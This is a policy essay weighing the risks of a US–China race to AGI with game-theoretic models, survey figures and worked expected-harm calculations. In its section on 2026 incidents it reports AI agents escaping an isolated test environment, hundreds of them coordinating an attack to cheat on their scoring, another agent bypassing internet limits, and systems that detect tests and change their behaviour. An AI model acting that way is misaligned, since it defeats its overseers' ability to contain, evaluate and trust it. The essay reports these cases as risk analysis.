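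Some people who have worked at those companies are more worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In an interview described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. The nonprofit that filmed him found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative.

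Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If both groups agreed that racing would increase the risk by half, racing would add ten percentage points for the worried group and 0.06 points for the sceptical group. They could therefore agree about the proportional effect of racing and still disagree about whether it matters.

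None of these surveys asked about racing. The nearest thing to an estimate of added risk is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026. It asked experts for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median answers were:

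| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The eight-point difference by 2100 is not the added risk of racing, because no government can simply choose one of these scenarios. Racing makes rapid progress more likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose these were the only two possibilities, and racing raised the chance of rapid progress from 40% to 65%, which are invented figures:

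- risk under restraint: 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 2% = 5.2%
- risk under racing: 0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 2% = 7.2%

Racing would add two percentage points to the risk. That estimate could be too high for loss of control alone, because the experts also counted disasters in which people misuse AI. It could be too low because a race may lead companies to take fewer precautions at any given level of capability, and because the question leaves out cases where humans lose control of AI but most people survive.

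### How rivalry lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) offers a simple model of why a race might make developers less careful. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

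Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, roughly the position of an American who considers Chinese AGI leadership as bad as extinction.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows how capable it or its rival is. If both start at 80% safety, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about one point. The effects are:

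- gain: 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008, because the team's AI would work 80% of the time and a rival's success would be worth nothing to it
- loss: 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, because the team already had a 50% chance of winning and its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster

The cut is worthwhile, so both teams make it and neither gets ahead. They keep cutting until safety reaches 50%, where the gain and the loss from another cut are both 0.005. The chance of a disaster is then 50%, though neither team wants one. If e were only 0.5, the gain from the first cut below full safety would be 0.01 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.005, no more than the loss, and neither team would start cutting.

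With n teams, the teams choose a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1. Five teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 would choose 20% safety. Adding teams can therefore lower safety, which is a concern for a race that includes several American companies as well as Chinese ones.

In this model, teams also take more risks when they know more. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams with µ = 1:

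| What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to hurry. Sarah Kreps argues that countries are less likely to go to war when they can follow each other's progress, but the same openness could make an AI accident more likely. Governments would still need that openness to check that both sides were keeping an agreement.

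These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that the first AI built determines the outcome, and that a team can make its AI perfectly safe if it is willing to go slowly enough. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a superintelligence would be safe, however slowly it is built, so a good deal of risk might remain even without a race. The result also depends on µ, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At µ = 2, two teams choose full safety even if e is 1. American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so they may have less need to cut corners to beat China than to beat one another.

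### When a shared catastrophe deters nobody

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger of a disaster at least limits how far the teams cut safety. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe may not deter anyone from moving first. Two countries are each able to deploy AGI. It is aligned with probability π, and an aligned AGI is worth V in total, of which the country that did not deploy it gets a share S. Deployment costs I. If the AGI is misaligned, each country loses D, whichever of them deployed it. The payoffs are:

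- for the country that deploys first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other country: SπV − (1 − π)D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I. The catastrophe, D, has cancelled out. With the invented values V = 100, I = 10, S = 0 and π = 80%, the payoffs are:

| Loss to each country, D | Deploys first | Other country | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 |
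| 5,000 | −930 | −1,000 | 70 |

Both countries would be better off if neither deployed, which would give each a payoff of 0. But each prefers to go first if it is sure that the other is about to deploy, even when the catastrophe is ten times as large. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region".

The result depends on each country expecting the other to deploy whether or not it does so itself. If holding back would persuade the other side to do the same, then holding back would be worth 0, and the prospect of losing 30 would be a good reason to wait. This is why a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues but not in Tan's. Tan explains that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already in progress. A Lowy Institute article making the same argument in plain language claims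 that the United States and China are already trapped in this way. That claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence that Beijing had not made superintelligence a national goal by early 2026.

This result also assumes that the two countries' AGI would be equally safe. If one country's waiting makes the other's AGI safer, a larger catastrophe is a stronger deterrent to going first. Suppose that if one country waited, the other would take more care, so that its AGI was 90% likely to be aligned instead of 80%. When D is 500, the country that waits gets −50, and going first is still better at −30. When D is 5,000, waiting gets it −500 and going first −930, so waiting is much better.

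The opposite can happen if a country thinks its rival is more careless. If Washington believed that American AGI was 80% likely to be aligned and Chinese AGI only 70%, the advantage of going first would rise from 70 to 120 when D is 500. Tan calls the additional 50 a "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI may be the most eager to build it first. Each side could believe that the other is more careless, though at least one would be wrong.

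Sharing the benefits of AGI would reduce the pressure to race. With the same numbers and equally safe AGI, the advantage of going first disappears once the other country is sure of getting about 44% of the benefits. Aschenbrenner would also offer China a share, but only after an American victory was clear. To slow the race in this model, the offer would have to come earlier, and Beijing would have to believe it.

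### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a cyber test. OpenAI invited two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, SMARTmania reports. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and cheat on it. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what the agents were doing, according to a *Bloomberg* article published in Greek by Insider.gr. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

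This was misalignment but not yet a loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop the agents. The incident also does not show how much competition contributed to it. A company in a hurry is more likely to leave gaps in its tests, but a careful company with no rivals might also have failed to foresee that hundreds of agents would cooperate in an attack.

The leading companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

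On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

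Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of a global catastrophe, will not slow a winner-take-all race. The pauses are some evidence against this, since two leading companies gave up time without an agreement that their competitors would do the same. According to SMARTmania, Irving thinks AI companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own.

But the model can also explain the pauses. A company whose agents attack another business may face lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Its competitors do not share those losses, so the losses do not cancel out. Tan also recommends making developers of unsafe AGI put up money that they could forfeit. Companies might therefore pause to avoid private losses and still race towards a danger that everyone shares. The August pauses were also short and partial, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra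 less than a week after restarting its largest run. The pauses show that competition does not always prevent a company from stopping for a few weeks, but stopping for a year would cost it far more.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner and Amodei would both let the United States use some of its lead to work on safety. A model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this idea some support. When both teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the hostility between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 therefore gives 60% safety if e is 0.5. But racing may increase hostility as well as the lead. If it widened the lead to 0.4 and raised e to 1, safety would fall to 40%.

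The lead also has to be long enough for safety researchers to finish something useful. Tan assumes that each extra year of safety research helps less than the one before. At a learning rate of 0.5 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, two years of research would make AGI 63% likely to be aligned, and a third year would raise this to 78%. A seventh year would add only two percentage points. If Yudkowsky is right that the work could take at least 30 years, a lead of a year or two would hardly help.

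The United States currently leads China by less than a year, and no single company can use that lead to pause for safety work. Several American companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors, so one that stopped for six months would probably fall behind another American company first. They would have to slow down together, as Amodei proposes. Advocates of racing cannot count the whole lead as time for safety work unless an agreement or a government order makes the companies slow down.

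There is still a reasonable argument for going fast now and slowing down later. Suppose American companies could build AGI in four years by racing or in five at a slower pace, and China would need five years either way. If the companies raced and then waited a year, they could release AGI no later than China and spend that year studying a nearly finished system. They would probably learn more from it than from the weaker models available today.

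This plan requires them to stop when they are closest to winning. The dangerous system would also exist for a year before anyone considered it safe, and in that time it could escape or spies could steal it. Since Chinese labs learn from American ones, racing might also help China reach AGI sooner, leaving less than a year for testing. The tests might also give false reassurance. Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour, and they worry that apparent success in aligning AGI would make companies and governments complacent.

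The leading country must also be willing to wait. Tan expects that a country which could verify that its rival was far behind would turn to safety. But if the country behind learned that its rival was about to succeed, it might rush out an unsafe AGI of its own. Trump has rejected calls for a slower pace, and the companies have so far given up only weeks, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could make a large difference. The argument for using a lead to slow down and work on safety is sound in principle, but there is little sign that the United States has a lead of the right length or would use it that way.

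### If China would be less careful

Racing could even reduce the risk of losing control if it kept a more reckless country from building AGI first. Using the alarmed estimates from the previous section, suppose China has a 60% chance of leading if the United States halts for many years, and a 20% chance if it races. Suppose also that the risk of losing control is 12% when China leads and 8% when the United States does. These last two figures are inventions:

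- risk under restraint: 0.60 × 12% + 0.40 × 8% = 10.4%
- risk under racing: 0.20 × 12% + 0.80 × 8% = 8.8%

Racing lowers the risk of losing control of AI by 1.6 points, from 10.4% to 8.8%. However, if rushing raised the risk posed by American AI from 8% to 10%, the overall risk would be 10.4% with or without a race. The case for racing is weaker still if the alternative is a slowdown of about a year or a verified agreement, because the United States would probably stay ahead anyway. It also depends on Chinese developers being less careful than American ones, and the incidents of 2026 are not evidence of that, since the companies involved included OpenAI and Anthropic.

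### A judgement about the difference

The table compares several views of how racing would change the risk of losing control of AI by 2100. Losing control includes cases in which most people survive but humans never regain control. The first row uses the calculation above. The other percentages are judgements informed by the surveys but not taken directly from them.

| View | Restraint | Racing | Change |
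|---|---|---|---|
| Racing keeps a less careful China from leading | 10.4% | 8.8% | −1.6 points |
| Misaligned AI is very unlikely to escape control | 0.1% | 0.2% | +0.1 points |
| Racing brings AGI sooner, with somewhat fewer precautions | 5% | 7% | +2 points |
| Alignment is hard, and restraint gains several useful years | 20% | 30% | +10 points |

A reasonable range for the effect of racing on this risk is therefore about −2 to +10 percentage points, with a middle value of about +2. The range leans towards an increase because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems, while racing reduces the risk only if China is less careful and American companies keep their standards. The middle value matches the earlier calculation from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, but this is weak confirmation because that calculation used an invented estimate of how much racing speeds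 up AI.

The type of restraint could affect the risk as much as the choice to race does. Yudkowsky would probably see little difference between racing and a one-year slowdown, because he expects superintelligence to kill everyone in either case. But he would put the added risk of racing far above ten percentage points if the alternative were a worldwide halt that lasted until someone had solved alignment.

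## When a war and unsafe AGI occur together

The estimates so far treat a US–China war and loss of control of AI as separate risks, and in the middle cases racing adds a percentage point or two to each. But some features of a race could raise both risks at once, and either disaster could make the other more or less likely.

### Causes that the two disasters share

Secrecy is the clearest shared cause of war and unsafe AGI. A government that hides its progress alarms its rival and keeps outsiders from finding its mistakes. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two outside organizations work out what its agents had done, which a classified project might never have allowed. Katzke and Futerman add that tight security would probably concentrate the work in a few places, where a single attack could destroy much of it, and might deter some of the best researchers.

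A developer that expects to lose the race if it waits will test its models for less time, and an army that wants those models quickly will deploy them with fewer checks. If a poorly tested system then misreads radar data during a crisis, leaders with only minutes to decide may act on the error.

Military control of AI is already growing. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), their contracts must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change the systems they use. The Pentagon has good reason to want this, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon during a war. But the company that built a model is often the first to find a fault in it, and such a clause could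 delay the repair. The memorandum does include some safeguards, requiring the systems to be controllable and the agencies to test them.

The memorandum followed a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let its systems be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* reports that Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic has sued, alleging illegal retaliation. Other companies may now hesitate to set their own limits.

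In current American policy, military adoption of AI is hard to separate from the race to AGI, although armed forces could adopt AI without such a race. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as the national security side of a wider effort to speed up AI and stay ahead of China.

Racing could also end the cooperation on safety that Washington and Beijing began in September. Their channel for AI incidents could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and their dialogue could spread better ways of testing models. If either government pulled out because it feared revealing too much, the risks of war and of unsafe AGI would both rise.

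### What correlation does to the sum

Shared causes make the two disasters more likely to occur together, but this matters less than it may seem. Suppose racing gives each disaster a 20% chance and restraint gives each a 5% chance. An observer thinks the two policies are equally likely, and under either policy the disasters do not affect each other. Then:

- chance of each disaster: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%
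- chance of both: 0.5 × (0.20 × 0.20) + 0.5 × (0.05 × 0.05) = 2.1%
- chance of both if they were unrelated: 0.125 × 0.125 = 1.6%

If this observer hears that a war has broken out, the chance that the country was racing rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance of loss of control from 12.5% to 17%. Both rise only because the war is evidence about the policy. Officials in Washington already know their own policy, so for them the chance of losing control stays at 20% if they are racing.

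Correlation alone also leaves the sum of the expected harms unchanged. If a war would do one unit of harm and loss of control ten, the sum under racing is 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 = 2.2. The sum is the same whether the two disasters always occur together (a 20% chance of both and an 80% chance of neither) or never do (a 40% chance of exactly one). A critic of racing who adds up the two expected harms and then adds a penalty for their correlation counts some of the harm twice.

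The sum does change if one disaster affects how bad the other is. Adding the two death tolls counts people twice if they would die in the war before misaligned AI could kill them. The correction is tiny for a conventional war, but if a nuclear famine had killed five billion people, extinction would kill about three billion more instead of eight. War could also make an AI accident worse, because a country with its power grid and government in ruins might fail to contain an accident it could otherwise have survived. The sum also changes if one disaster makes the other more or less likely.

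### Three barriers in succession

Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and concentrated power as three successive barriers a country would have to get past to win a race to superintelligence. They give no probabilities, but suppose a racing country has an 80% chance of avoiding war, then a 70% chance of keeping control of its AI, and then an 80% chance of keeping a small group from using it to seize power. The chance of getting past all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45%, even though the country would probably get past any one of them.

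Multiplying the figures is valid even if the barriers aren't independent, as long as each figure is the chance of passing a barrier given that the country has passed the earlier ones. But raising one figure may change the others. For example, a very close race might keep China from attacking, but it would also leave no time for safety work. If it raised the chance of peace to 90% but lowered the chance of keeping control to 50%, the overall chance of success would fall to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36%.

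Racing accounts for only part of the remaining 55% in the first example, because a country that holds back can fail too. If its chances of getting past the three barriers were 90%, 90% and 95%, it would get past all of them about 77% of the time, and racing would lower that by 32 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that any war ends a country's chance of success. A country could fight a conventional war over Taiwan and still go on to build AGI, so the war's effect on its AI programme matters.

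### How long a war would delay AGI

A war could delay AGI by cutting off the supply of chips. Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who runs the defence business of the software company Palantir, imagines China blockading Taiwan in 2027 and then invading. By 2028, in his scenario, work on frontier AI has stopped and companies have frozen data centre construction. Gallagher says TSMC makes 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to UDN's *美國AI命脈緊繫台灣 美前眾議員籲「加快軍售」*, a Taiwanese report on his article.

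American factories could not yet replace Taiwan's. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona, but they have to go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that turns them into finished processors. TechSpot reports this about the first Nvidia wafer made there. TSMC's own packaging plant in Arizona is not due to open until 2029. Taiwan's factories are also close together. Tom's Hardware reports that a researcher at the Hsinchu Science Park Bureau has suggested that one missile hitting the park could cut world output by 6% to 10%. That seems high for one missile, since TSMC alone has six large plants in the area, but a war would involve far more missiles.

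*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites estimates that the disruption to chip supplies would last anywhere from 20 months to perhaps 15 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a chip plant typically takes three to five years to build, so 20 months looks optimistic if TSMC's rivals need new plants. Fifteen years looks too long for AI, because the estimate covers microprocessors in general, and AI companies could outbid most other buyers for the chips still being made. A shortage of two to five years seems a reasonable guess.

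AGI would probably be delayed by less than that, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working and the government could pool them. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a trend of 10,000-fold growth in training compute from 2023 to 2030, or about 3.7 times a year. If growth stopped for 20 months, the largest training run would be about a ninth of the size it would otherwise have been. But the report also cites an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. If American companies together owned 80%, pooling would give one project two to eight times as many chips as a single company has now. Pooling could provide this increase only once, and training a model across many scattered sites is difficult, but it might make up for much of a short interruption.

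Algorithms would also keep improving. *AI 2027* attributes about half of past AI progress to better algorithms. If that's right, a four-year standstill in chips would set AI back by about two years, or somewhat more because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms.

### Who would come out ahead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because China has invested in making its own chips. *Taiwan war timelines* treats this as less certain, because China would lose foreign chips too. The answer probably depends on when the war happens. Each year that China buys fewer chips from abroad, it has less to lose, although the American position should also improve once the packaging plant in Arizona opens.

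A smaller American lead would leave less time for safety work. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur simulation posted on a forum, explores this using the fictional companies of *AI 2027*. If China has also stolen an important American model, the American lead falls to eight months when the invasion comes in November 2026 and to three months when it comes in March. The post concludes that slowing down for safety would be risky with an eight-month lead and close to impossible with a three-month lead.

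Those dates have passed or are passing without an invasion. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that only the American company loses chip supply. The post says that both countries would have to rely on domestic chips, but in its code the Chinese company's computing power keeps growing at its old rate. If the code treated both companies the same way, the American lead would shrink less. The post's general point, that a war could delay AGI and yet leave less room for caution, still seems right.

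### Wartime command and the end of restraint

Forum users have argued about whether a war would slow AI more by damaging the chip industry than it would speed it up by boosting military research. One commenter on *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a question on a play-money betting site, expects the chip shortage to have the larger effect because the war would be too short for military research to make up for it. *Taiwan war timelines* also predicts a slowdown. This seems likely for a war in the next two or three years, though the damage to the factories would last long after a ceasefire, and military spending could too.

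A war could affect how AGI is developed as well as when. *Taiwan war timelines* predicts that if American or Chinese leaders first took AGI seriously during a war, there would be secret national projects, attacks on factories and data centres, assassinations, and little opportunity for safety research or coordination. It adds that enough sabotage on both sides could delay AGI significantly.

A delay makes AI safer only if people use the time for safety research. Suppose AGI is four years away and safety researchers are working at full strength, so they would complete four years' worth of work before it arrives. If a war pushes AGI back to six years away but moves half of the researchers to military projects, the rest will complete only three years' worth, and AGI will arrive later and less safe. These figures are invented, but they show that the extra time has to add more safety research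 than the loss of researchers takes away.

An AI system that misbehaved would also be harder to stop if commanders relied on it in a war. OpenAI could pause its training runs in the summer of 2026 and lose only some time, but a commander who switched off a faulty model he was using to find enemy ships might lose his own ships. If an AI system did resist correction, it would be harder to overcome in a country that could not do without it.

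### When AI starts or widens a war

The delay could itself be a motive for war, as Triolo argued in 2025. Gallagher gave a similar warning on 28 October 2026, according to *美企防务主管：AI竞争或增强北京攻台动机* in the Singapore newspaper Zaobao. He said Beijing might take control of Taiwan to cut off American progress in AI if it thought the American lead was too large. Gallagher works for a defence contractor and wants faster arms sales to Taiwan, so he has reasons to stress the danger. The Chinese embassy replied that chip companies on both sides of the strait should cooperate.

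His argument is a problem for anyone who hopes a war would at least delay AGI, because the longer the delay, the more reason Beijing would have to start the war. If American dependence on Taiwanese chip packaging ends in 2029, a government that wanted to slow American AI by force would do better to act before then.

Fear of war might also produce restraint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical in which an American company builds an AI that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war if development continues, and Washington agrees to slow down under inspections that apply mostly to the United States. In return, China might get access to older models or a share of the economic benefits. If racing led to a deal like this, it could reduce the risk of losing control. But the threat has to be believable, which means a real chance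 that Washington ignores it and China attacks. It would be safer to negotiate the same deal before anyone made the threat.

An AI accident could start a war that neither government wanted. If a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into Chinese military networks during a Taiwan crisis, Beijing might take it for an American attack. If such break-ins happened once every two years on average, the chance of one during a two-month crisis would be about 8%. If racing doubled the rate, the chance would be about 15%. Assuming one break-in in ten led to war, racing would then add 0.7 percentage points to the chance that the crisis ended in war. The incident channel might lower this risk if the Chinese side believed the explanation.

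### How much the interactions add

The earlier middle case puts the chance of a US–China war at 12.5% under restraint and 13.8% under racing. If a war raised the chance of losing control of AI by ten percentage points under either policy, the added risk of war would raise that chance by only 0.013 × 10 = 0.13 points. Racing would have a larger effect if it also changed how much a war raises that chance, because the change would apply even to wars that would have happened under restraint. The figures below for the effect of a war are invented.

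| What a war does to the chance of losing control | Under restraint | Under racing | Effect on the added risk of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military command weakens safety | +4 points | +10 points | 0.138 × 10 − 0.125 × 4 = +0.9 points |
| Chip losses give researchers more time | −2 points | −5 points | 0.125 × 2 − 0.138 × 5 = −0.4 points |

The first row strengthens the case against racing, assuming a racing country has more capable systems to give its generals. The second row weakens it, because a delay removes more danger if there is a race. Accidents that widen a crisis also count against racing, while a deal made under threat of war would count slightly in its favour. These figures give a net effect of about half a point, which is small compared with the direct estimate of two points for loss of control.

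Which of the two rows matters more depends mostly on timing. In a war that began before 2029, with AGI still some years away, the loss of Taiwanese chips would probably matter more. If the war came when AGI was months away, the necessary chips would already be in American data centres, and the war's main effect would be to put a nearly finished system under military command. Racing makes the second kind of war more likely because it brings AGI closer.

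## How the verdict changes with the probabilities

Racing to AGI would probably make a Chinese lead less likely, and it would probably make a US–China war and loss of control of AI somewhat more likely. If expected harm is the right test, racing is better than restraint only if:

(reduction in the chance of Chinese AGI leadership × its harm) > (added chance of war × its harm) + (added chance of loss of control × its harm)

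If racing also made wars more likely to turn nuclear, the second term would have to include the extra harm from wars that would have happened anyway.

### A worked example

The three harms need a common scale. Let the death of everyone alive count as 100, so that one unit stands for 80 million deaths. The inputs below are illustrative, though each is within or near the ranges discussed earlier:

- racing cuts the chance of Chinese AGI leadership by 20 points, and a Chinese lead has a harm of 10, as bad as the death of a tenth of humanity: 0.20 × 10 = 2.0
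- racing adds 5 points to the chance of war, and a war has an average harm of 0.3: 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015
- racing adds 1 point to the chance of losing control of AI, which has a harm of 100: 0.01 × 100 = 1.0

The harm of war is so low because the estimate assumes that only 5% of wars end in a nuclear exchange, and that an exchange kills 500 million people, or about 6% of humanity. Conventional fighting that killed 100,000 people would add only about 0.001% of humanity to the expected deaths.

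Racing prevents 2.0 units of harm and causes 1.015, so it is better than restraint by 0.985 units. But if racing raises the chance of losing control by 2 percentage points instead of 1, it causes 2.015 units of harm, and restraint is better by 0.015. That margin equals 1.2 million expected deaths and comes entirely from the risk of war.

The next table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for restraint to become the better policy in the first case.

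| Input | Value in the example | Restraint is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of a Chinese lead | 20 points | below about 10 points |
| Harm of a Chinese lead | 10 | below about 5 |
| Added chance of loss of control | 1 point | above about 2 points |
| Average harm of a war | 0.3 | above 20 |
| Added chance of war | 5 points | (no value is high enough) |

Halving either of the first two inputs or doubling the third roughly removes the advantage of racing. The harm of war would have to be more than 60 times as large to have the same effect. The added chance of war cannot change the answer by itself, because even if war were certain, it would do only 0.3 units of harm.

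### When the risk of war decides the answer

War matters much more if it often leads to famine. If half of all US–China wars ended in a nuclear exchange and a famine that together killed 40% of humanity, the average harm of a war would be 20% of humanity killed (0.5 × 40%). The 5 percentage points that racing adds to the risk of war would then cause an expected harm of 1% of humanity killed, exactly as much as racing would prevent.

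These assumptions are hard to defend together. A famine could kill that many people, but 50% was the top of the plausible range for any use of nuclear weapons, and all-out attacks on cities are less likely. McGuire and Ottinger expect a US–China nuclear war to use a large share of both arsenals, and think even a limited one could kill "hundreds of millions to billions". But they put the chance that a war turns nuclear at 5%. If a nuclear war killed 40% of humanity, the average harm would be 2 and the war term 0.1, only a tenth of what a tie requires.

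A war could do harm beyond the deaths it causes. McGuire and Ottinger worry that a Western defeat would strengthen authoritarian governments and encourage Russia to attack a neighbour, though they leave this out of their figures. If a fifth of wars ended in a Chinese victory as bad as a Chinese lead in AGI, the average harm of a war would rise by 2. The war term would then be about 0.115 in the first example, too small to change the verdict. McGuire and Ottinger also think abandoning Taiwan could have some of the same effects, so this harm would not disappear if the United States stayed out.

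The risk of war can also decide the answer if AGI is unlikely to matter much. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that AGI will be powerful enough for either a Chinese lead or a loss of control to matter. The first and third terms shrink to a hundredth, but the war term stays the same, because governments can fight over a technology that ends up disappointing them. Restraint is then better by 0.005 units, or 400,000 expected deaths.

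| Case | Harm prevented | Harm from war | Harm from loss of control | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 2.0 | 0.015 | 1.0 | Racing, by 0.985 |
| Loss of control rises by 2 points | 2.0 | 0.015 | 2.0 | Restraint, by 0.015 |
| Average harm of war is 20 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Neither |
| AGI has a 1% chance of mattering | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.01 | Restraint, by 0.005 |

The last result is fragile. It holds only if racing adds more than about 3.3 percentage points to the chance of war, when the middle estimate was one or two, and if Beijing takes the race more seriously than the sceptic does. Someone who doubts only that AI will escape control, but thinks a Chinese lead would do real harm, should favour racing on these numbers.

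### A racer, a restraint advocate and an AI sceptic

People in this debate usually differ on several inputs at once. The table gives plausible inputs for three of them, using the same scale.

| | Racer | Restraint advocate | AI sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative to racing | Long American halt | Verified joint slowdown | Any slowdown |
| Reduction in the chance of a Chinese lead | 40 points | 5 points | 20 points |
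| Harm of a Chinese lead | 15 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Change in the chance of war | −2 points | +5 points | +5 points |
| Average harm of a war | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Change in the chance of loss of control | +1 point | +5 points | +0.01 points |
| Better policy | Racing, by 5.0 | Restraint, by 4.9 | Restraint, by 0.005 |

The racer's harm of 15 comes from the alarmed estimates for Chinese leadership, which give a Chinese lead a 17.5% chance of ending in lasting domination. If that would be as bad as everyone's death, the average harm of a Chinese lead is 17.5, or 15 after subtracting the risk of an American tyranny. The cautious estimates give a harm of 0.05 by the same method. Shorter periods of domination and the loss of Taiwan would raise both figures.

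The restraint advocate assumes a 20% chance that a war becomes a nuclear exchange that kills a billion people, which gives war an average harm of 2.5 units. War still accounts for only 0.125 of the 5.125 units of harm this advocate expects from racing. Someone who opposes racing mainly because of the risk of war over Taiwan must either expect a global famine or doubt that AI will matter much.

The racer and the restraint advocate also compare racing with different policies. If the alternative is a verified slowdown and the racer's other inputs stay the same, racing cuts the chance of a Chinese lead by only 5 points and prevents 0.75 units of harm. Restraint then wins by about 0.24, even though the racer thinks a Chinese lead would be terrible and that racing deters war. The restraint advocate would still prefer restraint if racing cut the chance of a Chinese lead by 40 points. The racer's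 conclusion therefore depends on no workable agreement with China being available, while the advocate's depends on racing making loss of control considerably more likely.

### The estimates worth improving

For most people who take AGI seriously, the most important input is how much racing adds to the risk of losing control. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, much as some people in the Cold War preferred being "dead" to "Red". If racing raised that risk by 10 percentage points and cut the chance of a Chinese lead by 20, a Chinese lead would have to be at least half as bad as everyone's death to justify racing.

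A high estimate of this risk can change the verdict even if it is probably wrong. Suppose someone sees an 80% chance that racing adds 0.1 points to the risk of losing control and a 20% chance that it adds 10. The average is 2.08 points, which is enough to favor restraint in the first example, even though this person thinks the added risk is probably tiny. Advocates of racing can apply the same reasoning to a Chinese lead. If it has a 20% chance of causing a harm of 50 and otherwise causes none, the average harm is 10.

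Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer if the inputs are related. Suppose AGI is equally likely to improve itself quickly or slowly. If it improves quickly, racing cuts the chance of a Chinese lead by 40 percentage points, and a lead would do 19 units of harm. If it improves slowly, racing makes no difference to who leads, and a Chinese lead would do 1 unit of harm. The average reduction is 20 points and the average harm is 10 units, as in the first example, but racing now prevents 0.5 × 0.40 × 19 = 3.8 units of expected harm instead of 2.0. Fast improvement would probably also make losing control more likely, so an analyst should work out the whole inequality for each case before averaging.

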